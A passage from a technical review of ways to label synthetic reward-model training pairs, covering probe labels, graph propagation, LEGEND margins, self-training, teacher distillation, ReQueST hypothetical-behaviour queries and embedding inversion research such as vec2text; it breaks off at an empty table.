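Galatolo and Beloucif used the 50,000 labelled pairs to train language models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. They compared each model with one trained directly on the 500 human-labelled pairs. A larger language model, Qwen 2.5 14B, judged responses to 500 prompts. The table also compares the models with ones trained on 50,000 pairs with random labels. Each entry gives the percentages of wins and losses for the model trained on probe-labelled pairs, and the rest are ties.

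| Model | Against 500 human labels | Against 50,000 random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 47.0 – 28.6 | 47.6 – 42.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 38.0 – 37.6 | 36.0 – 32.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 41.2 – 30.2 | 39.2 – 32.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.8 – 30.4 | 37.8 – 32.4 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 27.6 – 30.4 | 25.8 – 29.2 |

With the same number of human labels, the probe-labelled model wins at four of the five sizes and loses at the smallest. Because the comparison uses 500 prompts, the difference between wins and losses has a margin of error of about 7 points, so only the wins on Qwen 3 14B and Llama 3.2 3B are clear.

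Both sides of the comparison use the same number of human labels but very different amounts of training. The paper lists one pass over the data, 64 pairs per update and a warm-up of 100 updates, during which the learning rate rises. With these settings, the probe-labelled model would get about 780 updates from its 50,000 pairs, while the baseline would get 8 from its 500 and never finish the warm-up. The Llama 3.2 3B results fit this, as the probe-labelled model beat the baseline by 41.2% to 30.2%, almost the same as its 42.2% to 29.6% win over the model before any preference training.

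Random labels are a better control because they keep the texts and the number of updates the same. The lead on Qwen 3 14B shrinks from 18.4 points to 5 against random labels, and none of the five differences exceeds the margin of error. A small human evaluation of the same DPO setup gave mixed results. Probe labels beat random ones 42% to 28% on Gemma 3 4B, but the two tied at 28.1% each on Llama 3.2 3B.

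Galatolo and Beloucif also trained models on Nectar, a dataset where the probe is right 75–80% of the time, using a variant of DPO designed to avoid overfitting. Models trained on random labels beat those trained on the probe's labels at all five sizes, by 84.8% to 7.6% for Qwen 3 14B. This is harder to explain, and it suggests that success in these contests is an unreliable measure of label accuracy.

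The DPO baseline outperformed the probe on Gemma 3 4B with 1,000 human-labelled HH-RLHF pairs, and at every model size with 2,500.

### Similar prompts are not enough

The graph in *MemReward* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) links prompts rather than pairs of responses. *MemReward* trains language models by reinforcement learning on mathematics, general questions and programming. The reward is for correctness rather than preference, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Only 20% of the training prompts have known rewards, and the methods differ in how they use the rest. The table gives average scores on ten benchmarks for Qwen2.5-3B.

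| Rewards for the other 80% of prompts | Score |
|---|---|
| none (these prompts are left out) | 75.67 |
| self-training on the model's own confident answers | 72.55 |
| vote among the nearest labelled prompts | 75.97 |
| label propagation | 75.97 |
| MemReward | 77.02 |
| true rewards | 79.12 |

Plain propagation scored 0.30 points higher than leaving out the unlabelled prompts. Each score is an average of six runs, with a standard deviation of 0.7 to 0.8 for these two methods, so the gain could easily be chance. Propagation also did no better than a simple vote among neighbours, so passing labels through unlabelled prompts brought no visible benefit.

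This happened even though the seven nearest neighbours shared a reward label 80% of the time on average. The accuracy, precision and recall that Luo and colleagues report for their validation set imply that about 76% of its answers had the same label, so two answers picked at random would agree about 63% of the time. Neighbours agree more often than that, but their vote predicted only 77.5% of test rewards correctly. If the test set has a similar mix, always guessing the more common label would do almost as well.

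The gain is also small for a structural reason. The training method samples eight responses to each prompt and rewards each one relative to the group's average. Propagation over similar prompts appears to give all eight the same label, since they share a prompt, so none is above or below average and the model learns nothing from the group. Preference pairs would have the same problem, because a graph of prompts cannot be used to tell which of two responses to the same prompt is better.

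MemReward adds separate nodes for the reasoning and the final answer in each response. A graph neural network, which learns how much each node should take from its neighbours, then predicts the reward. Its predictions were right for 83.8% of test answers. For a question about how many days a supply of juice would last, each of the seven neighbouring prompts had between zero and five correct responses out of eight. The network still scored the five correct responses between 0.58 and 0.77 and the three wrong ones below 0.05, a separation that averaging the neighbours' labels could not have produced.

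However, better predictions may not explain most of MemReward's gain. On the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, the score rose from 62.72 with the labelled prompts alone to 68.10 with MemReward. When Luo and colleagues made the predicted rewards random by flipping each one with a probability of 50%, the score was still 67.09, so about four-fifths of the gain remained. They attribute this to the true rewards on the other prompts and to the comparison within each group of eight. Training on a wider range of prompts may also have helped.

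One side experiment does use human preferences, taken from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The model had to choose the better of two responses and earned a reward for matching the human choice. MemReward raised accuracy from 57.33% to 59.00%, compared with 63.00% when all the labels were available. On 450 test questions, that is seven or eight more correct choices, too few to rule out chance.

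### Reading the size of a preference

Feng, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *LEGEND*, start with pairs in which the safer response is already marked and estimate how much safer it is. First they find a direction for safety. A language model without safety training writes harmful answers to a set of harmful questions, and a template such as "I cannot answer that" supplies the harmless answers. Feng and colleagues subtract the last-token embedding of each harmful answer from that of its harmless counterpart, average the differences and scale the result to length 1. For a pair with embeddings $e^+$ and $e^-$ and a safety direction $v$, the size of the preference is

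$$\mu = v \cdot (e^+ - e^-).$$

They sort the pairs by $\mu$ into ten groups of equal size and assign the groups values $m$ from 0.1 to 1. The reward model then trains with the loss

$$-\log s(r_c - r_r - m),$$

which asks for a wider gap between the scores when $m$ is larger. Every $m$ is positive, even for a pair whose $\mu$ is negative, so the method never reverses the original label.

Average accuracy across four reward models rose by 2.05 points on one safety dataset and 2.34 on another. Averaging the margins of three trained reward models gave similar gains but took more than ten times as long for the largest model.

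The direction of the difference between two embeddings matters more than the distance between them. When Feng and colleagues used the difference as the margin without projecting it onto the safety direction, accuracy fell in most cases, by up to 3.99 points. Two responses can be far apart because they differ in topic or style, so graph propagation may have the same problem.

The direction may partly represent refusal instead of safety, since every harmless example came from a refusal template. Some of the resulting reward models favoured harmless answers unrelated to the question. The direction also depends on the language model that supplies the embeddings. When a 13-billion-parameter model replaced the 7-billion-parameter one, two of the four reward models did worse than they did without margins.

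### Applying these methods to synthetic points

The calculations in the probe and LEGEND would carry over most easily, because both accept any vector from the embedding space. Suppose a method shifts the two embeddings of a pair by $t_1$ and $t_2$. The projection onto a direction $w$ then changes by exactly

$$w \cdot (t_1 - t_2).$$

If both points move by the same amount, as in the toy example, the synthetic pair keeps its seed's label and margin. If they move separately, the formula shows which pairs have reversed or nearly reversed. A researcher could drop those pairs or give them a smaller margin instead of copying the label unchanged. The direction would have to come from the same layer as the synthetic points, which in LENS is the last layer, but the probe works best somewhat earlier. Because the LENS autoencoder uses the human labels, there would also be some agreement between the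 direction and the copied labels by construction.

MemReward's network would be harder to adapt because it needs separate embeddings for the prompt, the reasoning and the answer, while a LENS embedding combines the prompt and response in one vector.

The probe's 57–62% accuracy and the 80% agreement between neighbours both come from real text with known labels, and neither figure applies to synthetic points. For a synthetic point beside its seed, agreement with the nearest neighbour is automatic.

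A fairer test would hide the labels of some real pairs, propagate labels to them from the rest, and plot accuracy against distance to the nearest labelled pair. This would show how quickly propagated labels become unreliable with distance and suggest how far a synthetic pair can safely move from a labelled one. The test would still cover only the parts of embedding space where real text exists.

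## Labels from a teacher reward model

A teacher reward model labels a point with the function it learned from all its training data, while propagation uses the examples around that point. A second model, called the student, then learns from the teacher's labels. No published system appears to label preference pairs this way when they have no text, so the evidence comes from real text. In that setting, teacher labels help mainly when the method discards the uncertain ones, and they can do harm when the method compares scores from different prompts.

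### Which teachers can score a synthetic point

A hard label records only which point the teacher scores higher, while a soft label is the probability that the first point is better. If $m_T$ is the teacher's score for the first point minus its score for the second, the hard label is 1 when $m_T$ is positive and 0 when it is negative. The soft label is $s(m_T)$. For the synthetic pair S in the toy example, the gentle head gives a hard label of 1 and a soft label of 0.73, while the steep head gives 0 and 0.27.

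The teacher must be a reward head trained on the same embedding space as the synthetic points. A judge that takes text as input cannot score them, because they have no text. A head trained on a different embedding space may be unsuitable even if its vectors have the right number of coordinates. For example, Xu and colleagues take their embeddings from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a reward model whose vectors have 4,096 coordinates, the same number as those in LENS. Skywork's head would therefore return a score for a LENS vector, but that score could be meaningless because the head was trained on vectors from Skywork's own language model, which further training has changed. Using Skywork as the teacher would require generating the synthetic points in its embedding space.

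Tao and colleagues came close to this method when they scored synthetic pairs with a head trained on 100,000 comparisons, but they used the scores only to check the copied labels. Xu and colleagues' method, PerSPL, also comes close. It labels single embeddings by their scores without going back to the text, but each embedding comes from a real response.

### What a model learns from its own labels

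In the simplest arrangement, called self-training, the teacher and the student are the same model. For a label $y$ between 0 and 1, the loss and its slope are

$$\ell = -y\log s(m) - (1-y)\log s(-m), \qquad \frac{d\ell}{dm} = s(m) - y.$$

If the model labels a pair with its own soft label, then $y = s(m)$ and the slope is zero, so training on such pairs does not change the model, however many there are. If it uses its own hard label, training pushes the margin further from zero. When the margin is positive, the slope is $s(m) - 1$ and training raises the margin. When the margin is negative, the slope is $s(m)$ and training lowers it.

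| Head | Margin on S | Slope with own soft label | Slope with own hard label | Effect of hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 1 | 0 | −0.27 | margin rises above 1 |
| Steep | −1 | 0 | 0.27 | margin falls below −1 |

The two heads would become more certain of opposite answers, and neither would have any new evidence.

This argument treats each pair separately, but a real model uses the same weights for all pairs, so increasing one margin changes others. In a linear head, a step on one pair changes the margin of a second pair in proportion to the dot product of their difference vectors. Self-training can therefore correct a pair that the model narrowly gets wrong if it resembles many pairs that the model gets right. This again depends on the cluster assumption that similar pairs share an order.

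Hard labels are a poor choice when the two points are nearly identical. If no head in a family can separate two points by more than 0.01, the loss can only range from 0.688, when they are ranked correctly, to 0.698, when they are ranked wrongly. *Mind the Gap* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026) uses this effect to prove that, for families of networks that contain such pairs, a loss close to its minimum does not guarantee anything about the ranking. The paper proposes requiring a wider margin when two responses differ more in meaning. Soft labels have a similar effect for synthetic pairs, since a teacher with a margin of 0.01 would give a label of 0.5025 instead of 1.

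### Semi-supervised reward modeling

He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, tested self-training on real text. They combined eight public preference datasets into about 700,000 pairs and hid most of the labels. Their model reads a prompt with both responses and predicts the letter of the better one, A or B. The probability it gives that letter is its confidence.

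He and colleagues first trained Llama3-8B on one-sixteenth of the pairs, using their original labels. The model then labelled the remaining pairs, and they kept those with a confidence of at least 0.8, which corresponds to a Bradley-Terry margin of at least log 4, or about 1.39. They trained a new model from the initial checkpoint on the kept pairs and the originally labelled ones. They ran three such rounds. The scores below are average accuracy on RewardBench, a test with 2,985 pairs.

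| Llama3-8B | Training pairs | Share labelled by the teacher | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 0 | – | 51.99 |
| One-sixteenth of the labels | 43,750 | 0% | 68.83 |
| Round 1 | 95,150 | 54% | 78.98 |
| Round 2 | 290,750 | 85% | 82.78 |
| Round 3 | 351,750 | 88% | 84.19 |
| All labels | 700,000 | 0% | 86.21 |

Self-training closed 88% of the gap between the partly and the fully labelled model. A model trained on a quarter of the original labels, with no self-training, scored 83.72. The three rounds of self-training therefore had about the same effect as 131,000 extra labels, but the next 525,000 labels added only 2.5 points. Much of the self-trained model's closeness to the fully labelled model's 86.21 is due to how little further labels raise scores on this benchmark. He and colleagues chose the smaller starting set because it left more room for improvement.

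The final model also had roughly eight times as much training as the model trained on one-sixteenth of the labels, because its single pass covered eight times as many pairs. The comparison has no control with random labels or repeated human labels, so it doesn't separate the effect of better labels from the effect of longer training.

### What the threshold and the unlabelled text contribute

If a teacher's confidence is well calibrated, on average at least 80% of the pairs above a threshold of 0.8 have correct labels. The student therefore trains on more accurate labels than the teacher produces overall. He and colleagues warn that without any selection, self-training would produce a model no better than the original.

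Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) tested this in *West-of-N* on summaries of Reddit posts. A reward model trained on half of the human comparisons predicted 70.9% of held-out human choices. When they added pairs of new responses and kept every teacher label, accuracy fell to 70.2%. When they instead sampled 64 responses to each prompt and kept only the teacher's best and worst, accuracy rose to 72.5%, the same as the teacher's. The teacher compared two responses directly, which tends to be more accurate than scoring them separately.

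Pace and colleagues also prove a limit on the errors in such labels. Suppose the teacher's preference probability $P_T$ is within $\epsilon$ of the true probability $P^*$ on every pair. As the number of samples grows, the teacher's favourite pair satisfies

$$P^*(\text{favourite}) \ge P_T(\text{favourite}) - \epsilon \ge P_T(\text{any pair}) - \epsilon \ge P^*(\text{any pair}) - 2\epsilon.$$

If every judge would agree on the order of some pair, the last expression reaches $1 - 2\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the label is correct at least 80% of the time. But $\epsilon$ must cover every pair, including strange ones. A search through many candidates tends to find those that the teacher overrates, though Pace and colleagues saw no such effect with 64 candidates. A search over all vectors in an embedding space would have far more chances to find overrated ones. Pace and colleagues also filter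 out responses that are improbable under the language model. Synthetic points have no such probability, and the nearest equivalent is the step in LENS that keeps only the most probable latent codes.

A threshold works well only if the teacher's confidence is reliable away from its training data. If pair A in the toy example moves to $u = 2.5$, the gentle head has a margin of 0.5 and a confidence of 62%, so the threshold would discard the pair. The steep head has a margin of −2, so it would label the short response as better with 88% confidence, and the threshold would keep the pair. The gentle head is confident enough to pass the threshold only where $u$ is below about 1.6 or above about 4.4. Those pairs lie near a seed, so copying the seed's label would give the same result.

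Unlabelled text exposes the model to real responses of kinds missing from its labelled data, which a threshold cannot do. He and colleagues ran one experiment with no original labels, using PairRM, a small model already trained to compare responses. Its average score rose from 58.03 to 70.12 over three rounds. Accuracy on safety questions rose from 39.80%, which is worse than guessing, to 84.10% after one round. They suggest that the unlabelled data filled a gap in PairRM's earlier training. But accuracy on the "Chat Hard" questions fell from 53.29% to 42.98%.

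Self-training on varied new text can do more than widen existing margins, but the result is hard to predict. Gemma-2B, another model in the study, scored 35.96% on Chat Hard before self-training and 35.65% after three rounds. Training on all the original labels raised its score only to 37.50%, so the teacher's labels were not the only problem. Synthetic points made from the seed embeddings would add no new text, so they would lack what seems to have helped PairRM.

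### PerSPL and the level of a score

He et al. label pairs of responses to the same prompt, whereas PerSPL labels single responses. PerSPL trains reward models for individual users, each of whom has judged only a few pairs, and supplements those judgements with a shared pool of unlabelled responses. It predicts whether a user would like a response in the pool by comparing the response's score with a threshold, so scores must be comparable across prompts.

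Pair losses don't determine the level of each prompt's scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls a reward model "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device". In an example from Xu and colleagues, the preferred and rejected responses score 101 and 100 for one prompt, and 1 and 0 for another. Both pairs are in the right order, but comparing each preferred response with each rejected one gives the right order in only three of four cases, because 1 is less than 100. A threshold of 50 would label both responses to the first prompt good and both responses to the second bad.

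Subtracting the average from each pair turns both into 0.5 and −0.5, and all four comparisons then come out right. PerSPL doesn't subtract anything directly. It adds a penalty on the midpoint $c$ of each labelled pair, with a weight of 0.01:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{centre}} = \mathbb{E}[c^2], \qquad c = \frac{r_c + r_r}{2}.$$

Xu and colleagues prove that this penalty limits errors across prompts. Take the preferred response from pair $i$ and the rejected response from pair $j$. Their score difference is

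$$\frac{m_i + m_j}{2} + c_i - c_j.$$

When we average over both ways of choosing $i$ and $j$, the first-order effect of $c_i - c_j$ cancels. The logistic loss has a curvature of at most 1/4, which bounds the rest, so

$$L_{\text{cross}} \le L_{\text{pair}} + \tfrac14 \operatorname{Var}(c).$$

In the toy example, the midpoints are 2 for pair A and −2 for pair B, so the variance is 4 and the bound is 1.127. The actual cross-prompt loss is 0.596. Centering both pairs on zero reduces this loss to 0.127, the same as the loss within pairs.

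PerSPL then calibrates the scores separately for each user. It assigns 1 to the scores of preferred responses and 0 to those of rejected ones, then fits a curve that never falls as the score rises. If the scores −1, 0, 1 and 2 belong to a rejected, a preferred, a rejected and a preferred response, the fitted values are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, because the middle two values, 1 and 0, are in the wrong order and the method averages them. PerSPL labels a response from the pool "good" if its fitted value is above a threshold $\tau$, labels it "bad" if the value is below $1 - \tau$, and otherwise leaves it unlabeled. Xu and colleagues set $\tau$ between 0.6 and 0.9, depending on the dataset.

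PerSPL then reinitialises the model, trains it on both human and teacher labels, and labels the pool again. It always fits the curve to human labels alone, so earlier teacher labels affect the curve only through the scores.

### How much PerSPL's labels help

PerSPL had the highest average accuracy of the eight methods on all four benchmarks. For real Chatbot Arena users who had each judged 25 pairs, it predicted 83.0% of held-out choices, compared with 81.3% for the next-best method. On the Reddit summaries, with 100 labelled pairs per user, it predicted 70.7%, compared with 70.0% for the next-best method. On the other two benchmarks, which use simulated users, it led by about one percentage point.

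The ablations in the table show how much the teacher labels contributed to accuracy for users in the training set. HelpSteer2 is a set of rated responses with simulated users. It has two versions, and the users' tastes vary more in one than in the other.

| Training | HelpSteer2, less varied users | HelpSteer2, more varied users | Reddit, 100 pairs | Reddit, 150 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 70.9 | 65.4 | 69.5 | 69.0 |
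| Human labels and centering | 70.9 | 65.5 | 69.4 | 69.1 |
| Human and teacher labels, no centering | 66.5 | 62.5 | 63.7 | 62.5 |
| Human and teacher labels with centering | 71.6 | 66.0 | 70.7 | 70.9 |

Centering alone changes almost nothing, because it doesn't affect the order within a pair. Teacher labels lower performance by 2.9 to 6.5 points without centering and raise it by 0.5 to 1.8 points with it, a small gain compared with the damage that badly aligned scores can do. For users who weren't in the training data, the gain is between 0 and 0.6 points.

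Teacher labels also help less when the unlabelled responses differ from the labelled data. In a separate test with 20% of the human labels flipped, Xu and colleagues varied which language models wrote the unlabelled responses. Teacher labels added 3.21 points when these responses came from the same six models as the labelled ones, but only 0.66 when they all came from two other models. Synthetic points may differ from the teacher's training data in ways that text from another language model would not, so even a small gain is uncertain for them.

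### Synthetic pairs that join two prompts

Taken literally, the pairing rule in LENS joins points from different prompts. If a teacher labelled such pairs, the labels could depend entirely on an arbitrary constant. For example, the gentle head would label A− as better than B+ with 88% probability, but adding 10 to both scores in pair B would make it label B+ as better with more than 99.9% probability.

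Centering would put B+ at 1 and A− at −1, which agrees with the LENS rule that every preferred response beats every rejected one, but this agreement is only a convention. A centered score can reasonably mean "better than the usual alternative to this prompt", but it doesn't measure quality on a common scale. Sun and colleagues train on comparisons between responses to different prompts, using gold reward models instead of annotators. If a gold model was trained only on pairs of responses to the same prompt, its labels for these comparisons have the same ambiguity.

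The problem can also affect synthetic pairs made from a single seed, because LENS adds separate noise to the two embeddings and each embedding encodes the prompt as well as the response. Suppose we add $10u$ to every score of the gentle head. Both points of pair A have $u = 1$ and both points of pair B have $u = 5$, so the margins on the human labels don't change. Now suppose noise moves S2 from (2, 1) to (2.2, 1) while S1 stays at (2, 3). The original head gives S1 a score of 1.5 and S2 a score of 0.4, a 75% preference for S1. The altered head gives 21.5 and 22.4, a 71% preference for S2. Adding the same noise to both points would avoid this, and a centering penalty on the teacher would make such steep changes between prompts less likely.

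### Copying margins instead of choices

In reward-model distillation, the student learns to reproduce the teacher's scores. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, train on unlabelled pairs with the loss

$$(m_T - m_S)^2,$$

where $m_T$ is the teacher's margin and $m_S$ the student's. The student is a language model, and its margin depends on how much more probable each response has become since the start of training. This student needs text, but a reward head could use the same loss on synthetic points. Like the Bradley-Terry loss, this one ignores the level of each prompt's scores.

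The loss gives the margin a finite target, which stops it from growing without limit. With a hard label of 1, the slope $s(m) - 1$ never reaches zero, so training can keep pushing the margin up. Fisch and colleagues prove that this can lead direct preference optimisation to solutions where even the preferred responses are very improbable.

Soft labels also have a finite target, but the slope of their loss is much smaller at large margins. If the teacher's margin is 8 and the student's is 4, the slope is −0.018 with a soft label and −8 with the squared loss. The squared loss therefore trains the student to match extreme margins closely, including those that result from the teacher extrapolating badly.

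To test distillation on biased data, Fisch and colleagues relabelled pairs of Reddit summaries with an "oracle" reward model, which generally scored longer summaries higher. They selected training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. When it won half the time or less, every distillation method significantly beat direct preference optimisation. The best results in that range generally came from using five teachers trained on subsets with different length biases, because the student could learn from teachers that did not share the bias of its own data. This method requires knowing which bias to vary. An ensemble of checkpoints from a single training run did not improve results.

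On a dataset of helpful responses with no added bias, distillation from one teacher tied with direct preference optimisation at 48.2% each. Distillation from the ensemble beat direct preference optimisation 49.7% to 46.9%.

Later systems have changed what the teacher passes to the student. In *Z-Reward* (2026), the teacher reasons in writing and then gives a probability for each possible score. The student learns to match this distribution without writing out the reasoning, so it also learns how uncertain the teacher was. The reward models in *Thinking with DistilQwen* (2025) predict the single scores given by much larger teachers. *RM-Distiller* (2026) uses GPT-4o or Qwen3-14B to teach a student with 3 billion parameters, and compares its approach with methods that also use the teacher's written critiques and revisions.

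Other methods change which data the teacher labels. *RoboAlign-R1* (2026) scores videos of robots, using a teacher that takes about 2.8 seconds per video and a student that takes about 20 milliseconds. As the video generator improves, its output drifts away from the student's training data, so the teacher regularly scores new videos and the student trains on them. In *RM-OPD* (2026), the student writes its own judgements and the teacher supplies the probability of each token in them. Both methods provide teacher labels for the kind of data the student will encounter or produce in use. A synthetic point could serve the same purpose only if real responses to new prompts were likely to have embeddings near it.

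### Errors that pass to the student

Collecting more labels averages out disagreements among human annotators but does not correct a teacher's error. If a fraction $p$ of annotators prefer the first response and each label comes from a different annotator, the average slope is $s(m) - p$, which is zero when the student's probability $s(m)$ equals $p$. If a teacher instead gives a soft label of $q$, the slope is zero when $s(m)$ equals $q$. When $p$ is 0.7 and $q$ is 0.2, more teacher labels move the student closer to 0.2 instead of 0.7.

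Adding some human labels helps less than one might expect. With one human label for every seven teacher labels in the same region, the proportion in an eightfold LENS dataset, the student would settle at

$$\tfrac18 \times 0.7 + \tfrac78 \times 0.2 \approx 0.26.$$

PerSPL guards against this by giving the human labels 60–80% of the weight, however large the pool is. This protects the student only near the human-labeled pairs, because farther away there are no human labels to counter the teacher's labels.

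Using several teachers can expose some of these errors. For the synthetic pair S, the margins of the gentle and steep heads average to 0, which gives a soft label of 0.5. This is reasonable when the human labels support both heads equally. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that reward models trained on the same data do diverge in this way, and that optimising a language model against one did not necessarily raise its score under another. Ensembles reduced the problem but did not remove errors that all the members shared. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that, as an ensemble grows, independent errors cancel and the language model approaches the one that suits the members' average reward, including any bias they share.

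Eisenstein and colleagues also found that ensembles generalised better when their members came from separately pretrained language models than when they differed only in the final training. An ensemble of heads that take the same frozen embeddings as input is therefore the weaker kind. Teachers built on other language models would make more independent errors, but they can't score a synthetic point unless someone first turns it into text.

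## Turning the point back into something a person can judge

A decoder can turn a synthetic point into text or an image, which a person can then label. The label is a new human judgement, but of the decoder's output rather than the point. Researchers have collected human labels for computer-generated images and videos this way, but no published study appears to have done so for preference pairs made in a language model's embedding space.

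### Questions that people can't answer

In query learning, an algorithm makes its own examples and requests labels for them. To find the boundary between two classes, it can start with one example of each and request a label for the point halfway between them. The label shows which half contains a boundary, and the algorithm repeats the step on that half. Ten labels narrow the boundary's position to about a thousandth of the original distance.

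In early experiments, Baum and Lang used an artificial neural network, which returns an answer for any input, to define and supply the correct labels. In 1992 they reported an attempt to have people label handwritten digits instead. A typical query was a blur midway between a 5 and a 7, and people could not classify such images reliably enough for the algorithm to work. The theory behind query learning assumes correct answers, and a single wrong one can send the search into the wrong half of the search space.

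Under the cluster assumption, class boundaries tend to lie where examples are rare. This helps explain the blurs, because a search that moves toward a boundary also moves toward shapes that people seldom write.

The toy example shows why such queries are tempting. Suppose the gentle and steep heads are equally likely to be right. Another label for pair A would not help to choose between them, because both give its long response an 88% chance of winning. For the synthetic pair S, they give 73% and 27%, so a label would provide 0.16 bits of information about which head is right, where 1 bit would settle the question. But if the decoded pair is so garbled that the annotator has to guess half the time, the label provides only 0.04 bits, and if the annotator always guesses, it provides none. S is informative because no human label lies near it, but a lack of real examples nearby can also make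 its decoded version hard to understand.

### ReQueST: labelling hypothetical behaviour

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) proposes ReQueST, a method for training a reward model for an agent, a program that acts in a game or a simulated world. ReQueST balances how informative its queries are against how realistic they are.

First, a generative model learns from recorded behaviour which situations occur and what follows from each action. For images, a variational autoencoder compresses each frame into a latent code, much as LENS compresses embeddings. An optimiser then searches for a hypothetical sequence of events $\tau$ that maximises

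$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau).$$

Here $J$ estimates how useful a label would be, $p$ is the probability of the sequence under the generative model, and $\lambda$ sets the weight on realism. The user then marks each step of the sequence as good, unsafe or neutral, and an ensemble of four networks learns to predict these labels. The cycle repeats until the user is satisfied. The labels are categories rather than preferences, although Reddy and colleagues note that pairwise comparisons could work too.

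The optimiser pursues four goals, each with its own $J$.

| Goal | Purpose | Result in a car-racing game |
|---|---|---|
| most disagreement within the ensemble | get labels likely to change the reward model | car drives to the edge of the road and slows down |
| highest predicted reward | expose behaviour that the model overrates | car follows the road and turns |
| lowest predicted reward | collect examples of unsafe behaviour | car leaves the road as fast as possible |
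| greatest novelty | cover more kinds of behaviour | car stands still |

For $m$ networks with predictions $p_i$ and average prediction $\bar p$, the disagreement at one step is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} D_{KL}(p_i \,\|\, \bar p).$$

For the two heads and the pair S, this formula gives the same 0.16 bits as before. The formula does not account for whether a person could answer the question, so only the realism term protects the user from blurs.

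Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST in three domains. In the first, a classifier had to recognise the handwritten digits 0 to 4, although its training environment contained only 5 to 9. In the second, an agent had to reach a goal on a flat map without entering a trap. It started far from the trap in training and close to it in the test. The third was the car-racing game. The main baselines could request labels only for situations that arose in the training environment.

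ReQueST's final performance was at least twice that of these baselines. On the map, its reward model recognised every unsafe state and its agent never entered the trap. The baselines' reward models recognised no unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

On the digits and the map, much of this lead comes from the design of the tests. On the map, the baselines rarely came near the trap in training, so they had almost no chance to learn about it. In the digit test, ReQueST could produce the test digits because its generative model had learned from all ten digits, while the baseline could not produce them. A more comparable baseline drew random samples from the same generative model. ReQueST learned faster than this baseline on the digits and the map, and clearly beat it in the racing game. When the test conditions matched those in training, ReQueST did about as well as the original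 baselines or worse on the digits and the map. In the racing game, where the conditions always matched, it still beat them, mainly because their queries lacked variety and rarely showed unsafe driving.

The best weight on realism also varied by task. The map task worked best with no weight, the digits with an intermediate one, and the racing game with the strictest setting, which allowed only events that the generative model predicted. Some racing videos were incomprehensible even with a high weight, so Reddy and colleagues started each video from a real frame and restricted how the scene could develop.

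### Which labels came from people

In all three domains, the "user" was a program. For two of the tasks, it applied the true rules. For the digits, it was a classifier that copied the labels of the most similar images in a labelled collection. This classifier returns a digit for any image, even a blur, so these experiments leave out the problem that made Baum and Lang's method fail.

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the approach with human contractors in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*. Their agent had to collect apples in a 3D arena without falling off the edge or, in another version, without touching certain blocks. Twenty contractors spent a total of 160 hours exploring the arena, and a generative model learned from the recordings to produce video. A contractor then watched short clips of hypothetical behaviour and drew a curve for each to show how the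 reward should rise and fall. The agent acted at random in 500 clips, and another 200 showed behaviour that the reward model scored especially high or low.

In the arena with the edge, training involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than ordinary reinforcement learning, and all of them happened because contractors made mistakes while exploring. The finished agent ate two of the three apples on average, while ordinary reinforcement learning produced an agent that ate all three, after more than 900 falls.

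So people can give useful labels for situations that never happened, at least when the video is clear. But Rahtz and colleagues optimized only for the highest and lowest predicted reward. They left out disagreement within the ensemble, the goal most likely to produce something like the blur between a 5 and a 7.

### Recovering a text that someone wrote

Decoding text is harder to check than decoding video. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, developed vec2text to show that stored embeddings can leak private documents. It works on embedding models, which give similar texts similar vectors. For an embedding $e$ and an embedding model $\phi$, it looks for the text

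$$\hat x = \arg\max_x \cos(\phi(x), e),$$

where the cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.

One network generates a first guess at the text from $e$. The method embeds this guess, and a second network uses $e$, the guess, its embedding and the difference between the two embeddings to generate a better one. This correction step then repeats. For a sentence about the glass artist Nabo Gass, the first guess had the wrong birth date and birthplace, and its embedding had a similarity of 0.85 to $e$. The second guess reached 0.99 but still had the wrong day and town, and the fourth matched the sentence exactly.

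Using its widest search, vec2text exactly recovered 92% of 32-token passages from their embeddings by GTR-base, an openly available model. Without corrections, it recovered none. From an older OpenAI model's embeddings, it recovered 61% of passages of about 32 tokens but only 8% of passages of about 81 tokens, although the average similarity was 0.99 in both cases.

In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026), Elaasar and Lopes retrained vec2text for newer commercial models and tested it on texts of 60 to 80 characters. Using at most five corrections and a narrower search, the retrained vec2text recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions and 24.5% of general ones from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small embeddings. Some other attacks need less access, according to *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices* (2026), and require only a substitute for the embedding model or a few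 leaked pairs of text and vector.

LENS takes its embeddings from a chatbot model instead of a model trained to measure similarity. For language models of this kind, Nikolaou and colleagues give an algorithm, SIPIT, that provably recovers the exact input from hidden activations in time proportional to the text's length. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) addresses the same task using a matrix with one last-layer vector per token. A 300-token response has 300 such vectors, but LENS keeps only the last, so exact recovery from the full matrix doesn't show that a decoder could recover the text from one LENS embedding.

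### Decoding a vector that never had a text

All of these methods are meant to recover an original text. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025), which reproduces the vec2text experiments, defines inversion as generating a text approximately equal to the original. A synthetic point has no original text, so this definition doesn't apply to it.

Morris and colleagues created a similar situation when they added Gaussian noise to GTR-base embeddings to defend against vec2text. The table shows how well the noisy embeddings still worked for document search (from 0 to 1) and how closely the decoded text matched the original wording (BLEU, from 0 to 100). The similarities are calculated for embeddings of length 1 with 768 coordinates.

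| Noise per coordinate | Similarity to the original embedding | Search quality | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
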